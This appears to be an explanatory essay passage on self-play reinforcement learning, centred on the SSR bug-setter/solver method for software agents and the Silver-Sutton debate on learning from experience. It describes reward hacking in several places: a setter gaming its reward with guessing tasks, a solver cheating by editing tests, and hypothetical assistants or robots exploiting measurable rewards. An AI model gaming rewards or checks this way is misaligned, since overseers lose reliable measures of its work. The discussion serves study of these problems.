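In this kind of self-play, one copy of a model sets tasks and another tries to solve them. Absolute Zero, introduced in 2025, has a model write programming tasks that are likely to help it learn, then solve them. R-Zero trains a challenger and a solver together. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that such systems can learn little beyond what their model already knows and what follows from the rules of the game. The paper points out that a person who could only run short Python programs might master Python but would not learn what large software projects contain.

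Their own method, SSR, therefore uses real software projects. One language model plays both parts.

1. The bug-setter explores a project, works out how to run its tests and introduces a bug. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug.
2. A set of automatic checks confirms that the bug makes working tests fail and that every changed file contributes to it.
3. The solver receives the broken project and the missing tests, which define what the repaired code must do. It does not get a description of the bug in words.
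4. The system runs the original tests on the solver's repair. It restores the test files first, so that the solver cannot pass by changing them.
5. Training updates the model on the results of both parts. Failed repairs can become new bugs for the solver to fix.

The setter should make bugs that are difficult but not impossible. If s is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, its reward for a valid bug is

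1 − 1.8s

when s is between 0 and 1, and −0.8 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. An invalid bug earns −1. With eight attempts, a bug that the solver fixes once earns the setter 0.775, one that it fixes four times earns 0.1, and one that it fixes seven times earns −0.575.

A setter can score well under such a formula without teaching the solver anything. Suppose it sets a task in which the solver must guess which of four equally likely answers is correct. Over eight attempts, the setter receives an average reward of about 0.37. It receives exactly the same reward for a genuine programming problem that the solver fixes a quarter of the time. As the solver learns, it fixes the programming problem more often and the setter's reward for that problem falls. The solver never gets better at guessing, so the reward for the guessing task stays the same. The formula can therefore come to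 favour tasks from which the solver can't learn.

Showing the solver the tests makes it harder for the setter to create pure guessing games in SSR, but the checks do not measure whether a bug is worth fixing. Wei and colleagues discuss several ways a setter could maximise its reward. They also found that when they asked the model only to introduce bugs, it made superficial one-line changes, which taught the solver little. Training worked better when they told the model to remove larger pieces of code or undo past changes to the project.

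SSR raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The SSR-trained model stayed ahead of a version trained on problems and tests that people had written or selected. It also beat a version trained on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier rounds, which suggests that it helps for the setter to change with the solver. SSR reduces the need for human-written tasks, but it still depends on human knowledge, because the model had already learned from human code before this training began and practised on projects that people had written.

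### The dispute over learning from experience

In the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver of the AlphaGo project and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They say that a system trained only to imitate people will struggle to go beyond what people know, and that the supply of useful human data is running out. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, which began with human proofs and then learned from a much larger number of its own.

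Silver and Sutton extend their argument to problems without exact rules. They suggest that many real-world measurements could serve as rewards, such as a person's heart rate, exam results or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. A system could choose measurements to suit a person's goal, then adjust its choice if the person was dissatisfied with the results.

The main objection is that most real tasks have no score that stays reliable once a capable program tries to maximise it. If a health assistant were rewarded for lowering someone's resting heart rate, it could recommend more exercise or a drug that slows the heart. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that might hide things in the wrong cupboards to reduce visible clutter. They argue that reinforcement learning is especially likely to find such loopholes because it rewards any behaviour that raises the score.

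Silver and Sutton answer that people can correct a bad reward as they notice its effects. This could work for a messy cupboard, which its owner will soon discover, but it is less convincing when the harm appears years later or the person cannot judge the result. Even in programming, where tests provide an automatic score, Wei's team had to restore the test files and delete the project's history to stop the solver from cheating.

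The systems with exact checks support Silver and Sutton's claim that a program can learn from its own attempts well beyond its human examples, but they provide much less evidence about tasks where people disagree about what counts as success. Mathematics includes both kinds of task, since Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a theorem is interesting or a new concept is worth defining. According to Hubert and colleagues, how to teach a program this kind of taste is an open research question.
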